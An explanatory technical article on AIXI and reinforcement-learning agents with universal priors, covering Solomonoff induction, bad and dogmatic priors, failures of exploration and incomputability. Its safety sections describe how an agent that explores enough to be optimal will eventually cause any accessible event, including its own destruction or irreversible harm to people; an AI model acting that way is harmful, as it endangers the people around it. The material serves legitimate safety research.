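# Safety and alignment problems of reinforcement-learning agents built on universal priors

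## How a universal-prior agent works

A universal-prior agent is a mathematical model of a learner that starts by assigning some probability to every computable world, with more to simple worlds than to complicated ones. It updates these probabilities as data arrives and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. Safety researchers study it because its one-line definition is exact, so they can mathematically prove or refute claims about how such an agent goes wrong.

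AIXI combines two ideas that are decades older. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to choose a sequence of actions whose outcomes have known probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict data when the probabilities are unknown, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin soon afterwards arrived at the closely related idea of measuring complexity by program length. In 2000 Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* replaced the known probabilities in Bellman's method with Solomonoff's predictor. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) explains the mathematics more gently, adds results from the following twenty years, and includes algorithms that approximate AIXI on an ordinary computer.

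### Actions, percepts and histories

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 or −1 at the end of a game and 0 at every other step.

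The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action (or to probabilities over actions), and an environment maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. AIXI drops this assumption and uses the whole history as its state. Its environment may be mostly hidden from it, may never repeat a situation, and may contain traps, which are situations from which the agent can never return to high reward.

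### Weighing programs by their length

Solomonoff's idea is easiest to see with the actions left out, when the only task is to predict a string of symbols. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

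Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that the coin flips produce that program. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Short programs dominate the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, traces the construction to two old maxims. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, and the weights do the same by favouring short programs. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation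 that fits the data, and the sum includes every program that prints $x$.

One technical wrinkle has consequences. Some programs print a few symbols and then print nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. A probability assignment with this slack is a semimeasure. It is a function $\nu$ with $\nu(\epsilon) \le 1$ for the empty string $\epsilon$ and

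$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

for every string $x$, where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The missing part is the chance that no further symbol comes, which some researchers read as the agent's death.

### The mixture and its update

To get from prediction to action, the agent needs hypotheses that respond to what it does. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The only structural demand is that a percept may not depend on actions still to come. AIXI's hypotheses are all the semimeasures of this kind that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. The class includes every computable environment. The agent's overall belief is their weighted sum, the mixture $\xi$:

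$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The "XI" in AIXI is the Greek letter $\xi$, which denotes the mixture. The mixture takes the agent's actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to percepts.

As percepts come in, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted them well. After $t$ steps the weight of $\nu$ is

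$$w_\nu(\text{history}) = \frac{w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

The posterior is the agent's belief after the evidence. Suppose one environment assigns a red light probability 0.9 and another assigns it 0.3. Seeing a red light then triples the odds of the first environment against the second. An environment that assigned the actual percept probability zero permanently loses all its weight.

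The restriction to computable worlds is less limiting than it sounds if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a widely accepted conjecture, though Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

### Value, discounting and horizon

An agent that maximises "total reward" needs a total that exists. Over an endless life the plain sum can be infinite, and then it cannot rank policies. There are two usual remedies. One fixes a lifetime of $m$ steps. The other applies a discount, a sequence of non-negative weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite sum, so that distant rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is then the expected discounted reward from there on:

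$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if every reward lies between 0 and 1, as Leike assumes throughout.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, the horizon stays constant. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps always hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight. With power discounting, $\gamma_k = k^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

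The choice of horizon can matter a great deal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a world in which $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive steps of unrewarded work earn $l$ steps of holiday, each with reward 1. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps does best to work for about $\sqrt{m}$ steps and then rest until the end. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent postpones the holiday forever and earns no reward. An agent that knows this world perfectly makes the same mistake, so the infinite horizon causes it, not a failure to learn.

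### The AIXI rule

If the agent knew the true environment, which the literature calls $\mu$, it could simply compute the policy with the highest value in $\mu$. AIXI computes the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$ instead. For a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter's 2009 survey gives the action at step $k$ in one line. With each observation and its reward joined into a single percept $e_i$, the rule is:

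$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum in the formula runs over every program $q$ that would print the percepts $e_{1:m}$ if the machine $U$ ran it on the actions $a_{1:m}$. Each such program is a candidate world and contributes its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts are the agent's actual history, so a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing. The formula therefore applies Bayes' rule without a separate step. Each program is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy worlds, because a noisy world is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

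The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in one imagined future. To its left, maximisations over actions alternate with sums over percepts. The sums average over what the world might do, and the maximisations pick the agent's best reply. They alternate in time order because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, but it considers an opponent's moves where AIXI takes a weighted average over percepts. The outermost "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan. The agent carries out that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation.

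The weights in the formula do not add up to one, but this does not affect which action is chosen, since normalizing them would divide every action's value by the same number. Because two actions can tie for the highest value, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) treats AIXI as any policy that is optimal for the mixture. At least one such policy exists as long as rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount has a finite sum.

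### A worked example

Suppose the agent has two levers, left and right, and acts for two steps. Suppose only three programs exist, with lengths of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability the agent assigns to that program.

| Environment | Length | Share at the start | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Share after left pays 0 |
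|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 3 bits | 32/41 (78%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-right | 5 bits | 8/41 (20%) | 0 | 1 | 8/9 (89%) |
| Late-left | 8 bits | 1/41 (2%) | 0 at step one, 1 at step two | 0 | 1/9 (11%) |

Consider first a plan that begins with the left lever. With probability 32/41 it pays 1. The world must then be Always-left, and a second pull on the left brings the total to 2. With probability 9/41 it pays 0, and the agent's best reply is to switch to the right lever, which pays 1 with probability 8/9. The expected total is

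$$\tfrac{32}{41}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{9}{41}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9} = \tfrac{72}{41} \approx 1.76$$

A plan that begins with the right lever earns 2 with probability 8/41. Otherwise it earns 0 at step one and 1 at step two, because the left lever pays at step two in both remaining worlds. The expected total is 49/41, or about 1.20, and the agent pulls left instead.

Suppose the lever gives a reward of 0. Always-left predicted a reward of 1 with certainty, so its weight falls to zero, and the other two keep their ratio of 8 to 1. The expected reward is now 1/9 for the left lever and 8/9 for the right, so the agent pulls the right lever.

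The example also shows how AIXI explores without a special rule for doing so. A plan to pull left twice regardless of the first result has an expected total of 65/41. The agent's actual plan has an expected total 7/41 higher, and this difference is the value of the information in the first result. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI values information only to the extent that it expects to earn more reward by using it, so it stops exploring once it is sure enough of its world.

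A hypothesis with a small weight can still determine the agent's choice if it predicts a large enough reward. If Late-left predicted a reward of 10 at step two, the left lever would have an expected reward of 10/9 after the disappointing first pull. The agent would then stay with the left lever because of a hypothesis with a probability of only 1/9. A fixed cap on rewards limits this effect but does not remove it.

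### Dominance and the limit on prediction errors

The most useful property of the mixture follows directly from its being a sum of non-negative terms. If the true environment $\mu$ is one of the terms, the sum is at least as large as that term:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \ge w_\mu \, \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Dominance means that the mixture assigns every history, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment assigns it. That fraction is the true environment's prior weight.

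Dominance limits the agent's total surprise. If Always-right is the true world in the example, the agent sees a 0 and then a 1. It gave the first a probability of 9/41 and the second 8/9. The product is 8/41, which equals Always-right's initial share of belief. If the agent lived longer and kept pulling the right lever, its predictions for that lever would contain no further errors, because dominance prevents the product from falling below 8/41.

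The general argument has the same shape. The KL divergence of one probability distribution from another is the expected logarithm of the ratio between them, and it is zero only when they agree. Adding up the divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities over all steps, and taking the expectation under $\mu$, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}_t(\mu, \xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln \frac{\mu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu} = K(\mu)\ln 2$$

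The equality holds because the logarithm turns a product of step-by-step probabilities into a sum. The inequality follows from dominance. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the total error stays finite even if the agent runs forever, and the error at a typical step must shrink towards zero.

Solomonoff proved a version of this in 1978 for strings of bits. In Hutter's 2003 statement of the result, the expected sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant. For a source with $K(\mu) = 100$ bits, that is about 35, so the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, out of infinitely many. Similar bounds apply to bets on the data. Suppose each bet has a loss between 0 and 1, and a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected total loss of 10,000 on such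 a source. The expected total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is then at most about 1,800 higher.

For an agent that acts, the guarantee covers only the actions it takes. A lever the agent never pulls produces no percepts, so the agent's beliefs about it can stay wrong forever without adding to the sum. In Leike's terms, the agent learns the value of its own policy but does not, in general, learn the value of the alternatives.

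### In what sense AIXI is optimal

No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all the environments in its class, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Genewein and colleagues say this is the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and add that it does not get the highest reward in every environment. In the worked example, the agent earns a total of 2 in Always-left, 1 in Always-right and 0 in Late-left. Pulling left twice would have earned 1 in Late-left but nothing in Always-right. AIXI does not do this because Always-right is the more likely of the two.

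No agent could avoid such sacrifices. Hutter's 2003 paper shows this with two worlds that differ only in what the first action does. In one world, choosing action 1 first leads to reward 1 at every later step, while choosing action 0 first leads to reward 0 forever. In the other world, these effects are reversed. If an agent does not know which world it is in, either choice would leave it with reward 0 forever in one of them.

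A second example from the same paper shows how much harder acting is than predicting. The agent faces a large number of buttons, only one of which ever gives a reward. With 1,024 equally likely buttons, it takes 10 bits to identify the right one, but an unlucky agent presses all 1,023 wrong ones first. This is consistent with the ceiling on prediction errors because the agent expects each press to fail, with probability 1,023/1,024, then 1,022/1,023, and so on, and it is nearly always right. Its total surprise over the 1,023 failures is $\ln 1{,}024$ nats, or 10 bits. The number of failed actions can therefore grow exponentially with the complexity of the world, while the total prediction error grows only in proportion to it.

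Stronger claims for AIXI have not held up. In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected it to be universally optimal, and he supported this with a proof that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By 2009 he was writing that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking". Leike later proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that ignores its percepts, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. AIXI is still optimal relative to its prior, but how useful this is depends on how well the prior suits the agent's world.

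### What the definition takes for granted

AIXI's first assumption is a reference machine, the universal machine $U$ used to measure program length. A program for one universal machine runs on any other with an interpreter in front of it, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. In the lever example, the agent starts with the other lever if Always-right takes 3 bits on the chosen machine and Always-left takes 5. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that an AIXI built on one universal prior can score close to zero when another universal prior sets the weights.

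The theory puts no limit on computation. To choose a single action, the agent has to consult every program, including those that run forever without printing anything. No general method can identify those programs, so AIXI is incomputable and does not belong to its own class of hypotheses.

The agent is also modeled as separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives percepts, and nothing that happens in the environment can damage or rewrite the process that chooses its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is often false for an agent in the real world, whose hardware is part of its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason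 to think that the game is simulating the player.

Finally, the reward is a given number. In his 2003 paper, Hutter envisions humans eventually supplying it, so that they can dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong. Leike leaves aside where it comes from. In the equation, $r_k$ is part of the percept that a program prints, and two histories with the same rewards count the same, whether a supervisor gave those rewards for good work or they came from something else.

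## How the choice of prior decides what the agent learns

A universal prior needs a reference machine, and the theory does not specify which one. A bad choice causes a fixed number of extra errors in a program that only predicts, but it can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have earned, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

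A predictor can guess each next bit of a sequence produced by some program by choosing the bit that the programs with more total weight predict. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs that predicted it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated. If it is $K$ bits long, it starts with weight $2^{-K}$, so the total weight can halve at most $K$ times. The predictor therefore makes at most $K$ errors, however long the sequence is.

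On a different machine, the same program may need an interpreter of $c$ bits in front of it. The limit on errors then rises from $K$ to $K+c$, so a 100-bit interpreter adds at most 100 errors over infinitely many predictions. For a partly random sequence, the limit on total prediction error also rises by a fixed amount, because the machine affects this limit only through the complexity of the source.

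This guarantee relies on the next bit arriving whatever the predictor guesses, so that bit tests any false hypothesis that matters for predicting it. But an agent never tests a false belief about an action it never takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee by constructing two universal priors under which it behaves badly.

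### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for $m$ steps. Take an ordinary universal machine $U$ and build a new machine $U'$ from it. The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key, $s$, and runs the rest of the program, $p$, on $U$. At each step it flips the agent's action if the key has a 1 in that position:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t})$$

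The symbol $\oplus$ stands for this flipping. The new machine $U'$ is still universal because a key of $m$ zeros changes nothing, so any program for $U$ runs on $U'$ with $m$ extra bits.

Let $p$ be a world in which action 1 gives a reward and action 0 does not. On $U'$ this world has a version for every possible key, and all the versions have the same length and so the same weight. Half of the keys flip the first action and half leave it unchanged, so the agent expects the same reward from both actions. The agent may learn something about $p$ and the first bit of the key from the reward it receives, but it learns nothing about the second bit, so it faces the same tie at step two and at every later step. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

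The construction is artificial. Every program for the machine $U'$ is longer than $m$ bits, and its designer would have to rebuild it for an agent with a longer life. A predictor would also do badly on such a machine, since a bound of more than $m$ errors doesn't limit its errors in the first $m$ steps.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second construction also works for an agent that lives forever. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, any ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Then define an environment $\nu$ as follows. While the agent's actions match $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ assigns. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, it gives reward 0 forever, a condition that the paper calls hell. The new prior is a blend of the two:

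$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\xi'$ includes $\xi$ as a component, so it still gives some weight to every environment in AIXI's class and is itself a universal prior.

Suppose that $\pi$ is "always pull the left lever" and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent gives $\nu$ a probability of 100/101 and $\xi$ a probability of 1/101. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, and the agent has learned to expect this. The right lever would give a reward of 1 at every step, but the agent has never pulled it.

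The agent compares the two levers. If $\nu$ is right, pulling the right lever brings reward 0 forever. If $\xi$ is right, the best that can follow is reward 1 forever. The value of pulling the right lever is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{100}{101}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{101}\cdot 1 \approx 0.0099$$

The agent pulls the left lever because its value is 0.1, while the right lever's is at most 0.0099. That limit already includes the value of anything the agent might learn from the right lever, because it is calculated for the best possible future under $\xi$.

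The agent then receives its 0.1. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ differ only after a departure from $\pi$, they gave this percept the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1. The odds stay there while the agent keeps pulling left, even for a million steps. Only a pull of the right lever could separate the two hypotheses, and the agent would risk that only if it expected less than about 0.01 from the left lever. It therefore loses nine tenths of the available reward forever, although it correctly predicts what the left lever gives.

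A very small bias can produce this result. Leike and Hutter calculate that an interpreter of about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits is enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 7 bits, so a predictor that used the dogmatic machine would risk about seven extra errors in total.

A dogmatic prior can have the same effect in other tasks. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, the prior can keep it following a policy that is right one time in three, worse than tossing a coin. In a maze, the prior can keep the agent in any loop that gives some reward. Any Bayesian agent is vulnerable to this if its designer can weight the environments freely.

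A dogmatic prior does not always trap the agent. An agent that cares only about the very next reward still succeeds at guessing bits, because threats about the future don't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also do well in a fully observed world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, if their horizon grows without limit. Leike explains that exploring such a world takes a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing share of the growing horizon. If the horizon is fixed, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent in this kind of world too.

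### What this does to measures of optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence, which they described as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is its value at the start of life in every environment, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI maximises this sum, so it gets the top score by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

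AIXI's score can fall to nearly zero under a different prior. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull the left lever, and consider a world where that first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other leads to reward 1 forever. A universal prior can give this world 99.9 per cent of the weight. Under that prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, a dogmatic prior built around "do nothing" makes doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy.

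Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but it fails as a criterion for choosing between policies because every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that another policy does at least as well as policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and reward 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ in it, which contradicts the assumption.

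Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because the priors they construct rule out any guarantee that holds for every machine. They leave open whether an agent built on an ordinary programming language would be dogmatic about anything important.

### AIXI can stop exploring under any universal prior

An older result needs no specially chosen machine. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value still achievable from where it stands:

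$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history and $V_\mu^*$ is the value of the best policy for the true environment $\mu$. The strong version requires this gap to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires only that its average over time go to zero.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve this. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action pays 1/2 at every step, while an exploratory action starts a run of zero rewards that fills almost the whole of the agent's horizon. The agent learns the value of its own policy, so if it kept exploring forever, it would eventually expect almost no reward each time it started. But the true world keeps at least its prior weight in the agent's beliefs, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there. The agent can therefore always expect at least some fixed positive reward from staying safe, so it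 must eventually stop exploring. A second world could be identical up to that point, except that the exploratory action later leads to reward 1. In that world the agent never finds this out and falls short of the optimal value by 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either never gives a reward, or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving a reward from the beginning, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting times. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once early on has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so exploring is worthwhile.

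Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays is now 102/103. A further try costs one reward of 1/2, which lowers the value to 0.45 if the action never pays, and brings at most 1 if it does. The total is at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5 and stays below 0.5 at every later step. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 101, the agent will never learn this.

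### Agents that explore enough must try everything

Researchers have designed agents that do become optimal in every computable environment. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proved that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly shrinking threshold. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and it satisfies the strong version of the definition under suitable discounting.

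Occasional random actions would not be enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss events that can be seen only once every $2^t$ steps.

The paper's main result concerns the danger of exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal. The result assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, a condition called No Heaven. Single rewards of 1 may occur infinitely often, but the agent must not end up with near-maximal reward for the bulk of its horizon. The proof begins with the Try Everything Lemma. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow any given computable plan, for any given number of steps, from any situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise.

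To see why, suppose that the agent tries the plan five times and then never again. Another computable world matches the real one until a sixth try, after which it gives maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes a sixth try, its experience is the same in both worlds. It therefore stays far below the best achievable value in the second world, which contradicts the claim that it becomes optimal in every computable world.

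The theorem then follows from repetition. Call an event accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with probability above some $\varepsilon > 0$. The agent tries the plan infinitely often. After $n$ separate tries, the probability that the event has not happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a thousand tries, this bound is about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker, namely that the event happens or the situations that give access to it stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

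One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent either destroys itself or reaches a state where it no longer can. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could lose access to every means of self-destruction only by losing most of its abilities. The term would not fit a chess program.

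The theorem covers any event, not only harm to the agent. If a recurring situation lets the agent cause some irreversible harm to people, the agent will cause it unless it loses the ability to.

The definition of optimality does not count any of this as failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, and inside a trap even the best policy does badly. An agent can even satisfy the weak definition by entering a trap where the best policy is simple and the reward is low. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm built for such noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes there are no traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

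Dropping the No Heaven assumption does not easily solve the exploration problem. An agent that knew it would receive maximal reward forever could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. The three agents described above try everything even without the assumption.

### The dilemma for safety

To be certain of correcting every serious mistake about its world, an agent must test actions that may be fatal. If it leaves some actions untested, it relies on its prior to determine which ones. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) restate both points in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* and add that AIXI is not inherently cautious, since its prior determines whether it avoids a trap or heads into one.

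Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 at every step and can press a button that leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever. It presses the button if its prior gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6, but never does if that probability is 0.4. Unless the agent presses the button, its experience need not change the probability it started with.

Cohen and colleagues propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring. Other researchers have looked for a solution in the prior or in the data the agent receives before it acts.

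### Can a natural machine solve the problem?

Designers could avoid bad universal machines if some machines were more natural than others, but Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify the natural ones failed. He treated the choice of machine as a random walk in which the probability of moving from one machine to another depends on the length of the interpreter between them. The walk has no stable long-run distribution over machines, which would have identified the natural ones.

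Hutter has suggested a more modest test: a machine is acceptable if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs, but it does not exclude every dogmatic prior. In the lever example, one interpreter needs about 7 bits. The length of the other depends mainly on the standard machine and on how long it takes to describe $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and the policy "always pull the left lever" has a very short description. The test also requires someone to choose the standard machine, so the original problem of choosing a machine remains.

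*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Its prior still favours simple universes, and which universes count as simple still depends on the universal machine used to measure simplicity.

### Does a long training history help?

Cole Wyeth argues in the online essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that designers can correct an agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of actions and percepts before it starts to act. He is partly right, because the mixture treats actions as inputs, so the update is the same whoever chose them. In the lever example, a single recorded pull of the right lever with a reward of 1 would refute $\nu$. More generally, Leike discusses Hutter's theorem that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal along a history produced by another policy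 if that policy explores enough.

Training removes many bad beliefs, but the outcome still depends on the choice of machine, because a training record can rule out only hypotheses that disagree with it. A world that behaves normally for the first million steps and gives reward 0 forever after any later pull of the right lever fits every training record of up to a million steps. This world has a low weight on an ordinary machine, because its program must specify the date and the change of rules, but it can have a high weight on a badly chosen one. The agent also cannot work out when it has seen enough. Leike rejects a policy that explores until its estimates are close to the truth and then exploits them, because an agent that does not know the true environment cannot check how close its estimates are.

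Producing the record is the other difficulty. If the world contains traps, an agent or trainer that explores enough to settle every question will fall into them. If the trainer avoids the traps, the agent gets no direct evidence about them and must rely on its prior. Training works best where the trainer already knows which actions are dangerous and can demonstrate good alternatives.

### Accepting a subjective prior

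The remaining option is to treat the prior as a statement of what the designers know. Wyeth takes this view, writing that the choice of machine encodes knowledge and that an agent's refusal to explore when it judges the risk too high is "a reasonable feature not a bug". Cohen and colleagues also call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. As an example, they mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it, accepting that he might be missing a great deal.

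A dogmatic prior could serve as a safety device. If designers build the prior around a cautious policy, the agent will follow that policy as long as it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from it. But the agent will do no better than the policy it copies, and the protection ends when the expected value falls below $\varepsilon$, which may be when caution matters most. The designers would also need to write the cautious policy as a program, which would leave them little need for AIXI.

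For a less extreme prior, the subjective view is a defensible account of rational choice, but it gives no assurance of safety. The child's belief about jumping was good because he had learned a lot about falling from less dangerous experiences. An agent with a universal prior starts with no such experience, and the prior's weights come from program lengths on a machine that somebody chose. Some of the programs also describe worlds whose inhabitants might try to influence the agent's predictions. A designer who relies on the prior to keep the agent out of traps needs evidence that it gives enough weight to the real dangers, and the agent's record of successful predictions cannot provide that evidence.

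## What incomputability does to the guarantees

No computer can calculate the weights of a universal prior, so every agent people build must use a substitute. Theorems about AIXI do not automatically hold for these agents, and some of AIXI's guarantees fail for every computable agent.

### Why no program can compute the prior

To calculate the universal prior $M(x)$ of a string $x$, a computer would need to find every program whose output begins with $x$. It can run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever a program of $\ell$ bits finishes printing $x$, the computer adds $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total. The computer is said to approximate the prior from below because this total only rises and its limit is $M(x)$.

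But the computer cannot determine how far the total is from its final value. Suppose a 10-bit program has printed nothing after a billion steps. It may print $x$ later, which would add about 0.001 to the total, or it may run forever without printing anything. Deciding which is a form of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

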